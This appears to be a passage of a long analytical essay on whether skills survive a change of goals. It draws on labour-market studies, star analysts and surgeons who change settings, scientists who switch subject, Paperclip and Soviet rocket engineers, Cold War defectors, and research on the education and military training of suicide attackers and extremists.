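The workers who had nearly two years' worth of skills to learn lost the least in the long run, and they overtook people who had stayed in their old occupation. Some went back to education, and the share with a university or college degree rose from 6.2% to 9% within three years. Office clerks who became social workers had far more to learn than typists who became office clerks, but people who made such large changes did no worse than those who moved sideways.

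These workers had the usual reasons to learn, and most presumably had the same aims as before, so their progress shows how well adults can adapt to new tasks when little else changes. If converts in equally demanding work were still far behind after seven years, new tasks alone would be a poor explanation for the gap, though a gap after one year would be much less informative.

But the workers chose their new jobs, and the more ambitious may have chosen harder ones. Neffke and colleagues acknowledged in a 2022 revision that the earnings differences might partly reflect differences between the workers. In the published version, *Skill mismatch and the costs of job displacement* (2024), Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold attribute the earnings differences to the mismatch, not to intrinsic differences between workers who chose differently.

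Robinson's *Occupational Mobility, Occupation Distance, and Specific Human Capital* (2018) had already studied the direction of moves as well as their distance. In his American data, losing a job led people to move into less demanding occupations. Neffke and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their raw German data, but it disappeared once they compared displaced workers with similar people who had changed occupation without losing a job. They suspect that the American result may also reflect which workers lose their jobs. If many converts ended up in simpler work, a similar selection effect could explain it.

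Occupations also change while people are away from them. Dupuy, Raux and Signorelli (*Digitalization, Change in Skill Distance Between Occupations and Occupational Mobility*, 2026) used online job advertisements to track the tasks in different occupations during the 2010s. Most occupations became more digital, but in different ways. More workers moved between occupations that had grown more alike, and fewer between those that had grown apart. A bookkeeper who leaves her trade for a mission and returns after twenty years might do badly because the work now depends on unfamiliar software, even if she has forgotten nothing.

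### Why pay is a poor measure of skill

Gathmann and Schönberg's model makes one problem with wages explicit. A worker's pay depends on two things:

*wage = price of skill in the occupation × worker's productivity in it*

Suppose a surgeon earning 200 euros an hour at a private clinic moves to a mission hospital that pays 40. Her pay falls by 80% even if she operates as well as before. People who take up a cause often accept low pay, so wage data would make the change of goal look very damaging to their skills. Gathmann and Schönberg noted that workers in general may accept less money for tasks they like.

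Pay also falls when skills go unused. An office clerk who becomes a salesperson may still be able to keep perfect records, but her new employer has no reason to pay her for it. We cannot tell from a low wage whether someone tried to use a skill and failed or had no need to use it.

Economists have other explanations for lower pay after a job loss. Some firms pay long-serving employees more than their current work is worth, and a new employer will not do the same. Finding a good job takes time, and employers may be suspicious of someone who has been out of work. In the German study, the differences between the kinds of move came from daily pay rather than days worked, so longer unemployment in some groups does not explain them. This makes productivity a more likely explanation, but it does not rule out that the new occupation pays less for skill.

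Skill can also decline without a fall in wages. A teacher on a fixed pay scale who no longer cares about the subject might teach badly for years on full pay. The German records exclude civil servants and the self-employed, and a monk who works without a wage would disappear from them.

### Analysts who change firms

Direct measures of output avoid some of these problems. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, studied 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. An analyst who moves to another bank still follows companies and advises investors, so the tasks barely change. Yet 46% of those who moved did poorly in the following year, and the average drop in performance was about 20%.

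A star's performance would often decline without any move, because people tend to earn the label in an unusually good year. But this cannot easily explain how much the decline depended on the circumstances of the move. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda reported the following pattern in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008):

| Circumstances of the move | What happened to performance |
|---|---|
| All stars who changed firm, on average | Fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years |
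| To a firm with similar capabilities | Fell for two years |
| To a firm with better capabilities | No significant decline |
| With other members of the team | No significant decline |

Performance fell most among analysts who moved alone and those who moved to weaker firms. Analysts who took colleagues with them seem to have kept part of what had made them good. They may also have been in a stronger position from the start, since few people can persuade a whole team to follow them.

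CBS News' *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, a summary of the 2004 article, attributes 30% of a star's performance to individual ability and 70% to the firm, including its reputation, technology and training. Yet when analysts moved, their performance fell by closer to 20% on average, presumably because the new firm has a reputation and technology of its own.

Suppose one of these analysts had become a committed environmentalist, moved alone to a small clean-energy fund and seen his results fall by 20%. The move itself, rather than his idealism, might have caused the fall, since an analyst with no ideals might have done just as badly after moving alone to an equally small firm.

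How much a person's performance drops after a change of setting also depends on the work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* draws on American professional football to argue that the nature of a job can determine whether a star performs as well elsewhere. We should expect the performance of players who depend on split-second timing with a teammate to drop more when they change teams than that of players who mostly act alone. A preacher may likewise depend on knowing the congregation in a way that a translator of scripture does not.

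### Surgeons at more than one hospital

People are older after they change employers, so it is hard to be sure whether the move caused a decline in their performance. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying surgeons who work at several hospitals during the same period, because the same person can do the same operation in two places within a week. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who worked this way and used patients' deaths to measure their performance.

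Surgeons' results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently done there. Operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. Practice evidently helped partly by making surgeons more familiar with the hospital, perhaps with its equipment, nurses and anaesthetists.

The surgeons were all trained already, and the study measured the benefit of a little more recent practice, so it doesn't show that surgeons have to learn heart surgery again at each hospital. The numbers might also reflect referrals, since other doctors may send more patients to a surgeon whose results at that hospital are already good.

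Still, the surgeons had the same operating skill at each hospital, and their aims could hardly have differed. If their results can depend on where they have practised, a fall in performance after a move is weak evidence that a person's skill has changed. A fairer test of a surgeon who had joined a medical mission would measure their results at the old hospital, with the old team, soon after the change.

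### Scientists who change subject

Research papers can be used to study people who take on new problems. The impact of scientists' research falls as they move further from their past work, an effect called the "pivot penalty". The effect appears even when researchers' papers are compared with their own earlier papers, so it does not arise only because weaker scientists change subject more often. It also appears across many fields and has grown steeper over time.

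Scientists who choose to change subject may have run out of ideas in the old one. The research on the penalty therefore also covered moves prompted by outside events. Some scientists had to leave a line of work when earlier findings turned out to be unreliable, and others turned to COVID-19 when the pandemic began. In both groups, scientists who moved far from what they knew still faced the penalty.

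This looks like good evidence that expertise is tied to a subject, although a newcomer's paper may have little impact because nobody in the field knows the author, rather than because the paper is worse. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praised the data and the breadth of the work, but suggested that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer could also explain the result. It also questioned the use of journals instead of fields in the analysis, and called for more attention to the benefits of changing subject.

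An economist who turned to COVID-19 in 2020 had more to learn than a virologist who did the same, so we should expect a larger penalty for the economist whatever their aims were. To find an effect of aims, researchers would need to compare economists who moved equally far, some because they had come to care about the sick and others to get grants.

### People who changed career because their values changed

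None of these studies identifies the people whose goals changed when they switched jobs. The German records show when someone changed occupation and what happened to their pay, but not why they moved, and the studies of analysts, surgeons and scientists do not separate people by motive either. Some of the movers' goals had probably changed, but their results are mixed in with everyone else's. We therefore have a fairly good idea of how much skill people can lose when their tasks or setting change, but no comparable estimate for people whose goals changed too.

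Any attempt to find an effect of the new aim would depend on the choice of comparison group. In the German data, people who moved straight from one job to another tended to go to more demanding work, where the skills they lacked exceeded the skills they no longer needed by 1.7 months of schooling. The difference was 0.75 months for displaced workers who changed occupation, and the two amounts were about equal for people who had been laid off and claimed unemployment benefit. Converts who resign to join a mission have left by choice, so comparing them with people who had to take whatever work they could find would confuse the effect of the new aim with the effect of having a choice.

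Plant closures could also help, because they put recent converts out of work along with everyone else. Researchers could compare how the two groups do in new jobs equally distant from their old ones. Germany would be a good place for this, because employers there deduct a church tax from church members' wages, and tax records can show when someone joined. Joining costs money, so it is better evidence of a new aim than leaving, which saves money. But some people join only to marry in church or to get a child into a church school, so researchers would have to ask people why they joined.

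## Scientists who changed allegiance, from Operation Paperclip to Cold War defectors

Scientists who change sides often keep doing the same kind of work, so if their work gets worse, a change of task can't be the reason. A rocket engineer who worked for Germany in 1944 and for the United States in 1946 needed much the same knowledge in both years. But his case is a fair test of whether goals and skills are separable only if he had been devoted to the German cause or became devoted to the American one.

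### Recruiting the enemy's scientists

In July 1945 the US government began a secret programme to hire German scientists, engineers and technicians. Officials later called it Paperclip, after the clips on the candidates' files. Hagmann (2023), in *Physicists as reparations?*, describes two motives: "exploitation", to catch up in fields where US research was behind, and, increasingly, "denial", to keep specialists away from the Soviet Union. Paperclip and related programmes had brought in 642 people by the end of 1952.

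Because of the second motive, people sometimes received offers when no one needed their skills. Editha Karl-Kroupa had an international reputation for her research on radium, but when she arrived in 1953, most government laboratories had no interest in her or expected delays with her security clearance. Officials wrote to more than 20 companies, and after six months Monsanto hired her as an analytical chemist.

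Other recruits continued with almost the same work. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist, did research linked to the German air ministry from 1942 to 1945, working on selenium rectifiers, devices that let current flow in only one direction. In 1947 he joined the US Army Signal Corps laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, as a semiconductor specialist. In 1959, by then at a private company, he devised a way to isolate components on a single piece of semiconductor, an important step towards integrated circuits. He did his best-known work after the move, in a field he already knew, so his ability evidently did not depend on serving Germany. However, Hagmann gives no sign that serving Germany had ever mattered much to Lehovec.

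The Allies needed German experts as well as their documents. American teams screened about 3 billion pages from German factories and research institutes, yet the historian Douglas O'Reagan found that the Allies repeatedly had to work alongside Germans for long periods before they could use what they had taken. Much of the knowledge they needed was tacit, meaning that people gain it by practice and find it hard to write down. A recruit could easily withhold such knowledge, so his usefulness depended on willingness as well as skill.

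### How good was the rocket team?

The best-known recruits were Wernher von Braun and about 120 colleagues from Peenemünde, the German army's research centre on the Baltic coast, where they had developed the V-2 ballistic missile. The historian Brian Crim's *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex*, published by Library of Social Science, shows that some of the first Americans to assess them had a lower opinion of them than the celebratory account, in which the United States secured the world's best rocket engineers, who then took it to the Moon.

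Walter Jessel, a refugee from Frankfurt and a second lieutenant in US Army intelligence, screened the team in June 1945. Its largest group was technicians from engineering schools and industry. By Crim's account, they were party members from "Nazified" schools that turned out inferior engineers. Few members of the team felt able to make their own way without von Braun and Walter Dornberger, the general in charge of the V-2. Henry Robertson, a senior scientific adviser, did not think Dornberger was a first-rate technician either.

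Most of Jessel's doubts, however, were about the men's character. He described them as people who knew their bargaining power and would sell their weapon to whoever wanted it. He had been a journalist and had only a few days for his interviews, so he was better able to judge their politics than their engineering.

In an excerpt published as PBS's *Wernher von Braun's Legacy*, his biographer Michael Neufeld says von Braun was no better than many others at designing rockets but exceptional at managing huge engineering projects. Jessel could therefore have been right about many of the individual engineers, even if the team was formidable.

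Von Braun's team produced little at first, because Americans wanted to demobilise after the war and nobody was paying for large rockets. Von Braun spent part of the late 1940s writing a novel about Mars. Spending rose with the Korean War, and the team went on to develop missiles at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, launch the first American satellite in 1958 and manage the development of the Saturn rockets that sent people to the Moon. None of the Saturns failed catastrophically in flight.

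The engineers also brought much of their old working environment with them. At Redstone they designed and built rockets in-house, as they had at Peenemünde, and left only subsystems and mass production to contractors. One of them, Gerhard Reisig, said they had "more or less continued Peenemünde". Like the star analysts who changed banks with their teams, they may have kept abilities they would have lost by moving separately.

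Crim has also questioned how much difference the Germans made. He told DJangi (2025), in *How Operation Paperclip brought Nazi scientists to the U.S.*, that von Braun saved the country a few years of missile research, but that many experts doubt the space programme needed his team. This has little bearing on whether the team kept its skill, since a team can be skilled without being needed.

### The same rocket under Soviet control

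The Soviet Union took more German experts than the United States did in the first years after the war, but gave its German rocket engineers much less to do. Mick (2010), in *Serving Two Dictators*, estimates that around three thousand German experts were taken there between 1945 and 1947. Soviet forces rounded up most of them, with their families, in a single night in October 1946. About 150 were rocket specialists, led by Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's flight control system who had turned down an American offer.

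Gröttrup's people had technical training similar to that of von Braun's team but less experience with large rockets. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, only a few of the team he eventually led on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow, had worked at Peenemünde.

In 1946, while still in occupied Germany, Gröttrup had more influence over his work than von Braun had in America, and he helped restart V-2 production. The Soviet authorities then shut his team out of the main programme. They had planned this before the Germans arrived, so it was not a response to poor work in Russia. An order of August 1946, described by RussianSpaceWeb, set up the Gorodomlya branch to employ German engineers while keeping them isolated.

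The armaments minister responsible for the programme listed what the Germans had done in a top-secret report to Lavrenty Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police. Ustinov (1951), in *Memorandum of D. F. Ustinov to L. P. Beria on the Use of German Specialists*, went through it year by year:

| Year | What the Germans did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Helped to restore the V-2's technical documents, assemble ten of the missiles and test them in flight | The missiles flew, and Ustinov credited the Germans with considerable help |
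| 1948 | Designed the R-10, a longer-range successor, and sketched the larger R-12 | Nobody built either |
| 1949 | Designed the R-14, meant to carry three tonnes for 3,000 km, and sketched a winged missile | The ministry stopped the work, citing the missiles' size and unsolved technical problems |
| 1950 | Built a simulator for rocket controls and balances that measure forces in a wind tunnel | The main Soviet institute used them |
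| 1951 | Built more simulators and test equipment | Ustinov judged that the Germans no longer gave substantial help |

Ustinov blamed the decline on the Germans' long separation from modern science and technology. His explanation is easier to believe because it reflected badly on him, since his own ministry had imposed that separation. Gröttrup had made the same complaint at the end of 1948, when he told visiting officials that further work on the R-10 was pointless unless his team could do experiments.

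Historians disagree about how much influence the unbuilt designs had. Olaf Przybilski sees the cone shape of several of Gröttrup's rockets in the later work of Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet designer. Boris Chertok, an engineer who worked with both men, found nothing German in the R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957. Even if Przybilski is right, the Germans supplied only ideas for rockets that Soviet engineers built. Korolev saw the Germans as competitors and had his own rocket to promote, with about the same range as the R-10.

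Gröttrup's engineers probably had poor results because they lacked the chance to use their ability, not because they lost it when they had to work for a cause they disliked. When the ministry gave them three months to design a missile with the R-14's range and payload, they produced a detailed design that used a swivelling combustion chamber to steer. Ustinov listed problems the design left unsolved, so it shouldn't be rated too highly, but Gröttrup's team didn't have the chance that von Braun's had to test its ideas, find the mistakes and try again.

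Mick's evidence on motivation is more useful, because some of the deported specialists plainly rejected the cause they were serving. Soviet officials recorded that one man, identified only as K., worked well even though he said he could not live among enemies. Ferdinand Brandner, an ardent National Socialist who designed aircraft engines, worked so hard on a new engine, hoping it would get him home sooner, that his German colleagues resented him. Some specialists on Gorodomlya deliberately reduced their efforts from 1947 or 1948. Evidently a skilled person can work well for a state he hates if he has a reason to, and can also hold back. Neither reaction required these men to change their ultimate goal, which for most of them was to go home.

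### What von Braun wanted

Mick describes most German engineers as patriotic conservatives who thought of their work as apolitical. One specialist told Soviet officials that he still held National Socialist beliefs but did not care which country he worked for, as long as he had a job and an income. If he meant it, his move from a German employer to a Soviet one was much like an ordinary job change.

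Von Braun had a stronger attachment to the work itself. In Tedeschi's interview *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know, and When Did He Know It?*, Neufeld said that von Braun had dreamed since the 1920s of flying into space and leading an expedition to the Moon, and still hoped in the 1970s to go up on the space shuttle. This ambition made him willing to take money from anyone who would pay for rockets. He compared military funding to a golden cow and said the only question was how best to milk it. Jessel had likewise identified the team's main motive in 1945 as "continuance of the work".

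We should be careful with Wernher von Braun's own account of his motives, because after the war it helped him to be seen as someone who had always dreamed of space travel. The V-2 killed people in London and Antwerp, and more people died as prisoners building it than were killed in the attacks. But his conduct also suggests that he put rockets first. In 1944 the Gestapo briefly arrested him after learning that he had privately called space travel his main aim. He also visited the tunnels where concentration camp prisoners built the missile, at least 12 times by Neufeld's count. He still kept working for the programme day and night.

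Neufeld also describes Wernher von Braun as a German nationalist who was loyal to the army, so he may have had two final aims, a strong Germany and a flight to the Moon. Defeat ended his work for a strong Germany, and the United States offered to fund work that might lead to the Moon. His aims may therefore have changed in part, but the one his engineering served most directly did not. In that case, all three views predict that he would keep building good rockets.

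### Four defectors

Scientists who defected out of conviction seem to offer a better test, because they gave up a comfortable life for a cause. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist who had studied under Enrico Fermi, was working at Harwell, Britain's atomic research laboratory, when he disappeared with his family in the summer of 1950. Five years later he reappeared in Moscow. According to *Half Life* (Turney, 2015), he said he had left because of harassment and misgivings about nuclear weapons.

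Pontecorvo worked mainly on neutrinos both before and after he defected. In 1946, while working in Canada, he proposed a way to detect these particles, which pass through almost everything, by looking for the rare chlorine atoms that they turn into argon. At Dubna, the Soviet research centre where he spent the rest of his career, he suggested in 1957 that neutrinos might change from one form into another. In 1959 he proposed an experiment to find out whether there was more than one type, and in 1969 he and Vladimir Gribov worked out how the known types could turn into each other. A reviewer of the biography *Half Life* in *Physics Today* considered this work significant, though the idea of two types had come from someone else.

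Pontecorvo had much more trouble testing his ideas. Physics World's *Was Bruno Pontecorvo a spy?* reports that his biographer, the physicist Frank Close, blames a shortage of money and a ban on foreign travel that lasted until 1978. Physicists elsewhere carried out the experiments. Close's (2016) lecture summary, *Half-Life*, gives Pontecorvo's years in the Soviet Union as part of the reason he never won a Nobel Prize. His theoretical work survived the move better than his experimental work, as we would expect if he had kept his skill but lost his equipment.

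It is not clear that Pontecorvo's final aims changed. According to the CIA's review of Frank Close's biography *Half Life*, he was devoted to science, gave little thought to politics, and joined the communists because they opposed the fascists who had persecuted his family. Close suspects that he panicked about his old communist ties and did not realise he could never come back. He seems to have wanted to do physics throughout, whether he left out of conviction or panic.

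Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, American electrical engineers and communists who belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring, had firmer political beliefs. Both had worked for the Signal Corps at Fort Monmouth and then on radar at Western Electric. They fled in 1950 as the ring collapsed, and took the names Joseph Berg and Philip Staros. In Prague they designed a computer for aiming anti-aircraft guns. From 1956 they ran a laboratory in Leningrad that built small computers for controlling machinery. In 1962, after Nikita Khrushchev visited the laboratory, the Soviet government approved the microelectronics centre near Moscow that they had been promoting. Sarant lost much of his influence after Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

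The two men accomplished more in the Soviet Union than they had in America, despite working in a new language and in a branch of electronics that was partly new to them. This is impressive, because scientists who move to unfamiliar subjects usually see the impact of their work fall. But the Soviet state gave them a laboratory to run, which neither had done in America. They had also been passing American secrets to Moscow for years before they moved there, so they changed employers to suit an aim they already had, and may have worked harder as a result.

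Klaus Fuchs used the same calculations to serve both the Western bomb projects and the Soviet Union. He joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the following year. In 1941 he started work on the British atomic bomb project and soon began passing its results to Soviet intelligence. From 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, on how explosives could compress a bomb's plutonium core, and he gave the Soviet Union details of the design. He then headed theoretical physics at Harwell until he confessed in 1950. After nine years in prison he moved to East Germany, where he became deputy director of a nuclear research institute.

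Fuchs's case can't show whether skill survives a change of aim, because the same calculations helped two governments at once, leaving no earlier and later work to compare. It does show that a scientist can do excellent work for years for an employer whose cause he only partly shares. Until 1945 this took little effort, because Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all wanted to defeat Germany. Their interests clashed while he was at Harwell, but he still did his job well enough to keep it. Fuchs said in his confession that he had come to doubt Soviet policy, which might have been the start of a real change. But as soon as he left prison, he went to live in a communist state and rejoined the party.

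### How much these cases should count

If a scientist's final aim stayed the same, good work after a change of sides fits the swappable-goal view and the co-shaping view equally well. We usually can't be sure whether the aim changed, so the case is only weak evidence.

We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose we start out thinking that the two views are equally likely to be right. On the co-shaping view, a scientist whose final aim changes has a 70% chance of doing visibly worse work, and one whose aim stays the same has a 10% chance, because of age or bad luck. On the swappable-goal view the chance is 10% either way. A scientist then changes sides and works as well as before. If we knew that his final aim had changed, this would be three times as likely on the swappable-goal view:

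*0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3*

We should then raise our confidence in that view from 50% to 75%. But suppose there is only a 20% chance that his final aim changed. The chance of good work on the co-shaping view is now

*(0.2 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.78*

The ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.15, and our confidence should rise only to about 54%. Eight independent cases of this kind would provide as much evidence as one in which we knew the aim had changed. Von Braun's 120 colleagues don't count as 120 independent cases, because they moved, worked, and succeeded or failed together.

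Some of the Germans may have come closer to a real change. Crim writes that von Braun and many of his colleagues became born-again Christians after they moved to Alabama. They kept the same jobs and colleagues, so if their faith gave them new final aims, their case is a good test of whether skills survive a change of goals. The Saturn rockets suggest that their engineering did not suffer. But von Braun also used religion in speeches that warned of Soviet progress in space, and there is no sign that he came to care less about rockets. Adding a new aim may disturb a skill less than giving up the aim it was developed to serve.

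The closest Soviet case was Johannes Hoch, a flight control expert on Gröttrup's team. He applied for Soviet citizenship and tried to join the Communist Party, and around the end of 1950 the authorities moved him to Moscow to work on anti-aircraft missiles. Chertok thought he could have become one of the country's chief designers. Gröttrup's wife suspected that Hoch had secretly been a communist already, in which case he too had changed employers without changing his goals. He died of appendicitis soon after the move, before anyone could compare his work as a volunteer with his earlier work as a deportee.

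## Whether education and military training make extremists more effective

People who join violent movements bring skills they acquired for other reasons. A student may have taken a degree to get a good job, and a soldier may have trained to defend the country he now wants to attack. If skills can serve any goal, these should make people more effective extremists. Researchers have tested this by comparing extremists with and without such education or training.

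If educated extremists do better than less educated ones, some of their ability has probably carried over, but we can't tell from this comparison how much they lost when their aims changed. Suppose a degree is worth 10 points on a test of planning before people join a movement and 4 points afterwards. Members with degrees would still outscore those without, even though they had lost more than half of their advantage.

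### Education, age and suicide attacks

*Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) uses Israeli Security Agency reports on Palestinian suicide attacks between September 2000 and August 2005. The data include the age and education of 148 attackers, who carried out 135 attacks. These records agreed with biographies that Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had published of some of the same people.

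The average attacker was 21. Benmelech and Berrebi counted people as educated if they had studied beyond high school, even without finishing a degree. By this measure, 18% of the attackers were educated, compared with 8% of the Palestinian population. The researchers assumed that the organisations valued targets in cities of more than 50,000 people above those in smaller places, and civilian targets above military ones.

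| Outcome | Older attackers | Educated attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Target in a large city | 4 percentage points more likely for each year of age | No clear difference |
| Military target | No clear difference | 13 points less likely |
| Failure or capture | 4 to 5 points less likely for each year of age | 15 to 16 points less likely |
| Deaths, among those who reached a large-city target | Higher with age | 5.9 more than for less educated attackers |

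Benmelech and Berrebi concluded that organisations gave more important targets to older and more educated attackers, though each trait was associated with a different measure of importance. The results on deaths are also mixed. Educated attackers killed fewer people than others did at less important targets, which is odd if education had made them more capable in general. Neither age nor education was clearly related to the number of people injured.

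The estimate for education is based on few people. Of the 106 attackers who were not stopped, about 24 were educated, and they included three of the five who killed the most people. A few very deadly attacks could therefore account for much of the difference.

The results on failure may partly reflect commitment rather than skill. Benmelech and Berrebi counted 42 attackers as failures, and 7% of them were educated, compared with 23% of the rest. But the failures included people who panicked or changed their minds, as well as people whom police or bystanders stopped, and changing one's mind doesn't show a lack of skill.

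It is still important to include attackers who failed. An earlier study by Berrebi put the share of educated attackers at 55%, about three times the share Benmelech and Berrebi found. The earlier study left out people who failed or were caught, and Benmelech and Berrebi think this selection effect may explain part of the gap.

### The organisation's choice

Attackers did not usually choose their own missions, so a good record may reflect the mission and not the person. Attacks on civilian targets killed an average of 5.0 people and attacks on military targets 0.3. Since educated attackers were 13 percentage points less likely to have a military target, we should expect them to have killed more people even if education made no difference to their ability:

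*0.13 × (5.0 − 0.3) = 0.6 more deaths per attacker*

The same reasoning applies to age. A 25-year-old was 28 percentage points more likely than an 18-year-old to have a target in a large city. Attacks there killed 6.2 people on average, against 1.4 elsewhere, so the age difference would add about 1.3 deaths. These estimates are rough because the averages depend partly on whom the organisations sent, but the effects are large compared with the overall average of 3.7 deaths per attack.

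Benmelech and Berrebi reduced this problem by comparing attackers who had the same kind of target, but they could not remove it, because an organisation knows things about its recruits that are not in any security file. It might give its calmest recruits the best-prepared missions, and those recruits might also tend to be educated. The economist Gary Becker, whom they quote, suggested that recruits also choose, and that those with good prospects in ordinary life would agree to die only on a mission that was likely to succeed.

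Education may also be a proxy for general ability. Benmelech and Berrebi assumed that educated attackers either were already more able or had learned something useful, and their data can't separate the two. The difference matters because general reasoning could survive a change of aim under all three views. A more informative test would be whether a particular skill, such as a salesman's ability to read strangers, worked as well for the new cause.

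These attackers gave up their lives, so they are more likely than Wernher von Braun to have wanted their cause to succeed for its own sake. But some may have wanted honour, a reward after death or benefits for their families. Others may have supported the cause since childhood, in which case they took on new tasks without changing their final aims.

### When jobs are scarce

*Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (2012), a follow-up study, came closer to a natural experiment. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor reasoned that when work is scarce, more capable people become available to armed groups. Palestinian organisations had more volunteers than they could use, so they could be more selective when this happened. The study compared the backgrounds of 157 attackers with unemployment in their home districts during the previous three months, counting people without work as unemployed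 even if they were not looking for it.

When unemployment was one percentage point higher, the next attacker was 1.4 points more likely to be educated, 0.6 points more likely to be over 20 and 0.8 points more likely to have been involved in earlier violence. Attacks in large cities also became more common. If these recruits were more effective, attacks should have become deadlier or failed less often, but Benmelech and colleagues found no consistent change in either.

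They suggested that chance affects the results of an attack more than it affects the choice of attacker or target. That is plausible, since the number of people killed or wounded in an attack ranged from none to 181. A ten-point rise in unemployment would have raised the share of educated attackers by only about 14 points, and 157 cases are too few to reveal the modest effect this might have on results. The study provides good evidence that organisations select recruits by ability when they can, but little evidence that this ability improves results.

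### Veterans among American extremists

The main source on military training is START's *Mass Casualty Extremist Offenders with U.S. Military Backgrounds* (2023), a brief from a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. It covers 451 people with US military backgrounds who committed extremist crimes between 1990 and 2022. START classed 170 of them (37.7%) as mass-casualty offenders. The comparison group was extremist offenders in the same database who had never served.

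START described offenders with military backgrounds as 2.41 times more likely to be in the mass-casualty class. The figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common. We can convert it as follows:

*odds with a military background = 0.377 ÷ 0.623 = 0.605*

*odds without one = 0.605 ÷ 2.41 = 0.251*

*likelihood without one = 0.251 ÷ 1.251 = 20%*

Offenders with military backgrounds were a little under twice as likely to be in the class as otherwise similar offenders. This is a large difference, and no other personal characteristic in the analysis, including mental health problems and a criminal record, predicted membership as strongly.

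But the class includes everyone who intended to kill or injure at least four people, even if they never got beyond planning. The 170 offenders were involved in 144 plots, and nearly three-quarters of these failed or were foiled before anyone was harmed. The 37.7% therefore mainly measures what people intended to do.

The results of the plots are more relevant to skill. Thirteen of the 144 plots by people with military backgrounds (9.0%) killed four or more people, compared with 5.2% of plots by people without them. Marine Corps Times' *What ties violent extremists together* (2023) reported that military-trained offenders were almost twice as likely to succeed. At the lower rate, we would expect seven or eight such attacks among 144 plots, so the difference is five or six attacks, which could easily be due to chance rather than training.

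### Ambition or skill

Later that year, in *The Mobilization Puzzle*, Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023) from the same consortium analyzed what offenders attempted separately from how well they did it. They first compared the kinds of crime offenders chose, and found that military experience was associated with larger ambitions rather than simply with violence. Offenders with military experience had 2.48 times the odds of choosing a mass-casualty crime over a non-violent one, and 1.87 times the odds of choosing it over a smaller violent one. Military experience was not clearly associated with choosing a smaller violent crime over a non-violent one.

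The study's next analysis covered 1,532 pairings of a person with a violent plot and used two measures of success. The looser measure was whether the offender used a weapon at all, which happened in 30% of pairings. The stricter measure was whether the offender achieved the plot's aim, which happened in 19%. Military experience did not clearly predict success on either measure. This is a fairer test of skill than the raw success rates because it accounted for the plot's size and difficulty, the type of target, and whether the police had a tip or an informant.

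The analysis found no clear effect of military experience, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. The odds ratios were 0.67 for the looser measure and 1.74 for the stricter one, where 1 would mean no difference. The published standard errors imply plausible ranges of roughly 0.2 to 2.3 and 0.8 to 4.0, and the second range leaves room for a substantial benefit. The analysis also held some of the offenders' preparations constant, so the estimates would miss any effect that military experience had by helping people to prepare.

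Still, Jensen and colleagues found strong evidence about ambition and only weak evidence about skill. Someone who thinks of himself as a soldier may plan larger attacks whether or not he can carry them out. Large plots also fail more often than small ones, so a simple count of successes could understate the skill of more ambitious plotters.

Other details fit poorly with the idea that the best-trained people become the most dangerous. In START's June brief, about 27% of offenders with military backgrounds had combat experience, both among mass-casualty offenders and among the rest. The mass-casualty group was more likely to have left the forces through an administrative or punitive discharge. Nearly two-thirds of those who had left did so at least six years before their plots, which is enough time for unused skills to fade. The combat figures are probably too low for both groups, though.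 Jensen, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Radicalization in the Ranks*, took their data on military extremists from public sources and warned that such sources often omit combat experience.

According to *Plot details in extremist activity based on prior military experience*, which used the same database, the belief that military skills make violent plots more effective is largely untested. Civilians may be able to learn comparable skills elsewhere. The study found that veterans were more likely to lead plots, while people still serving were more likely to follow. Veterans might lead because they learned how to in the military, or because their comrades admire their service.

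In some cases, the extremist aim came before the training. According to Task & Purpose's *Military service a major factor in extremist attacks, study finds*, the Department of Defense has said that many extremist groups encourage their members to enlist and gain useful skills. A member who enlists for this reason trains to serve a cause he already holds, so his later ability is not evidence of whether skills survive a change of aim. He still counts as an offender with a military background.

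Research on the leaders of armed groups also suggests that military experience affects what people are willing to do. In a summary published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, groups whose leaders had combat experience were predicted to cause more than three times as many deaths from terrorism in a year as groups whose leaders had none. Leaders' prior military training was associated with fewer deaths. *Militant Leadership and Terrorism in Armed Conflict* explains this kind of difference by arguing that formal training restrains leaders from using terrorism. If so, some trained leaders cause less harm because they have kept some of the values they learned with their skills. That would fit the co-shaping view, although people who choose a formal military career may already have differed from other fighters.

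### Why so many engineers?

Engineers are unusually common among violent Islamists, which might suggest that movements recruit them for their technical skills. The Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), a summary of a talk by the political scientist Steffen Hertog, reports that about 44% of violent Islamists whose subject of study was known had studied engineering. Engineers were about three times as common among educated members as among graduates in general.

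Hertog found no evidence that groups recruited engineers for their technical skills. He argued that only a few members of a group need such skills, and that military experience would be more useful to it than an engineering degree. Some organisations did give engineers specific technical jobs, but many engineers in Hamas held senior management posts unrelated to engineering. Their ability to organise people may have carried over, but the number of engineers alone doesn't show that their engineering skills did. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that put scientists to work on weapons, is a better case for testing whether technical skills carry over.

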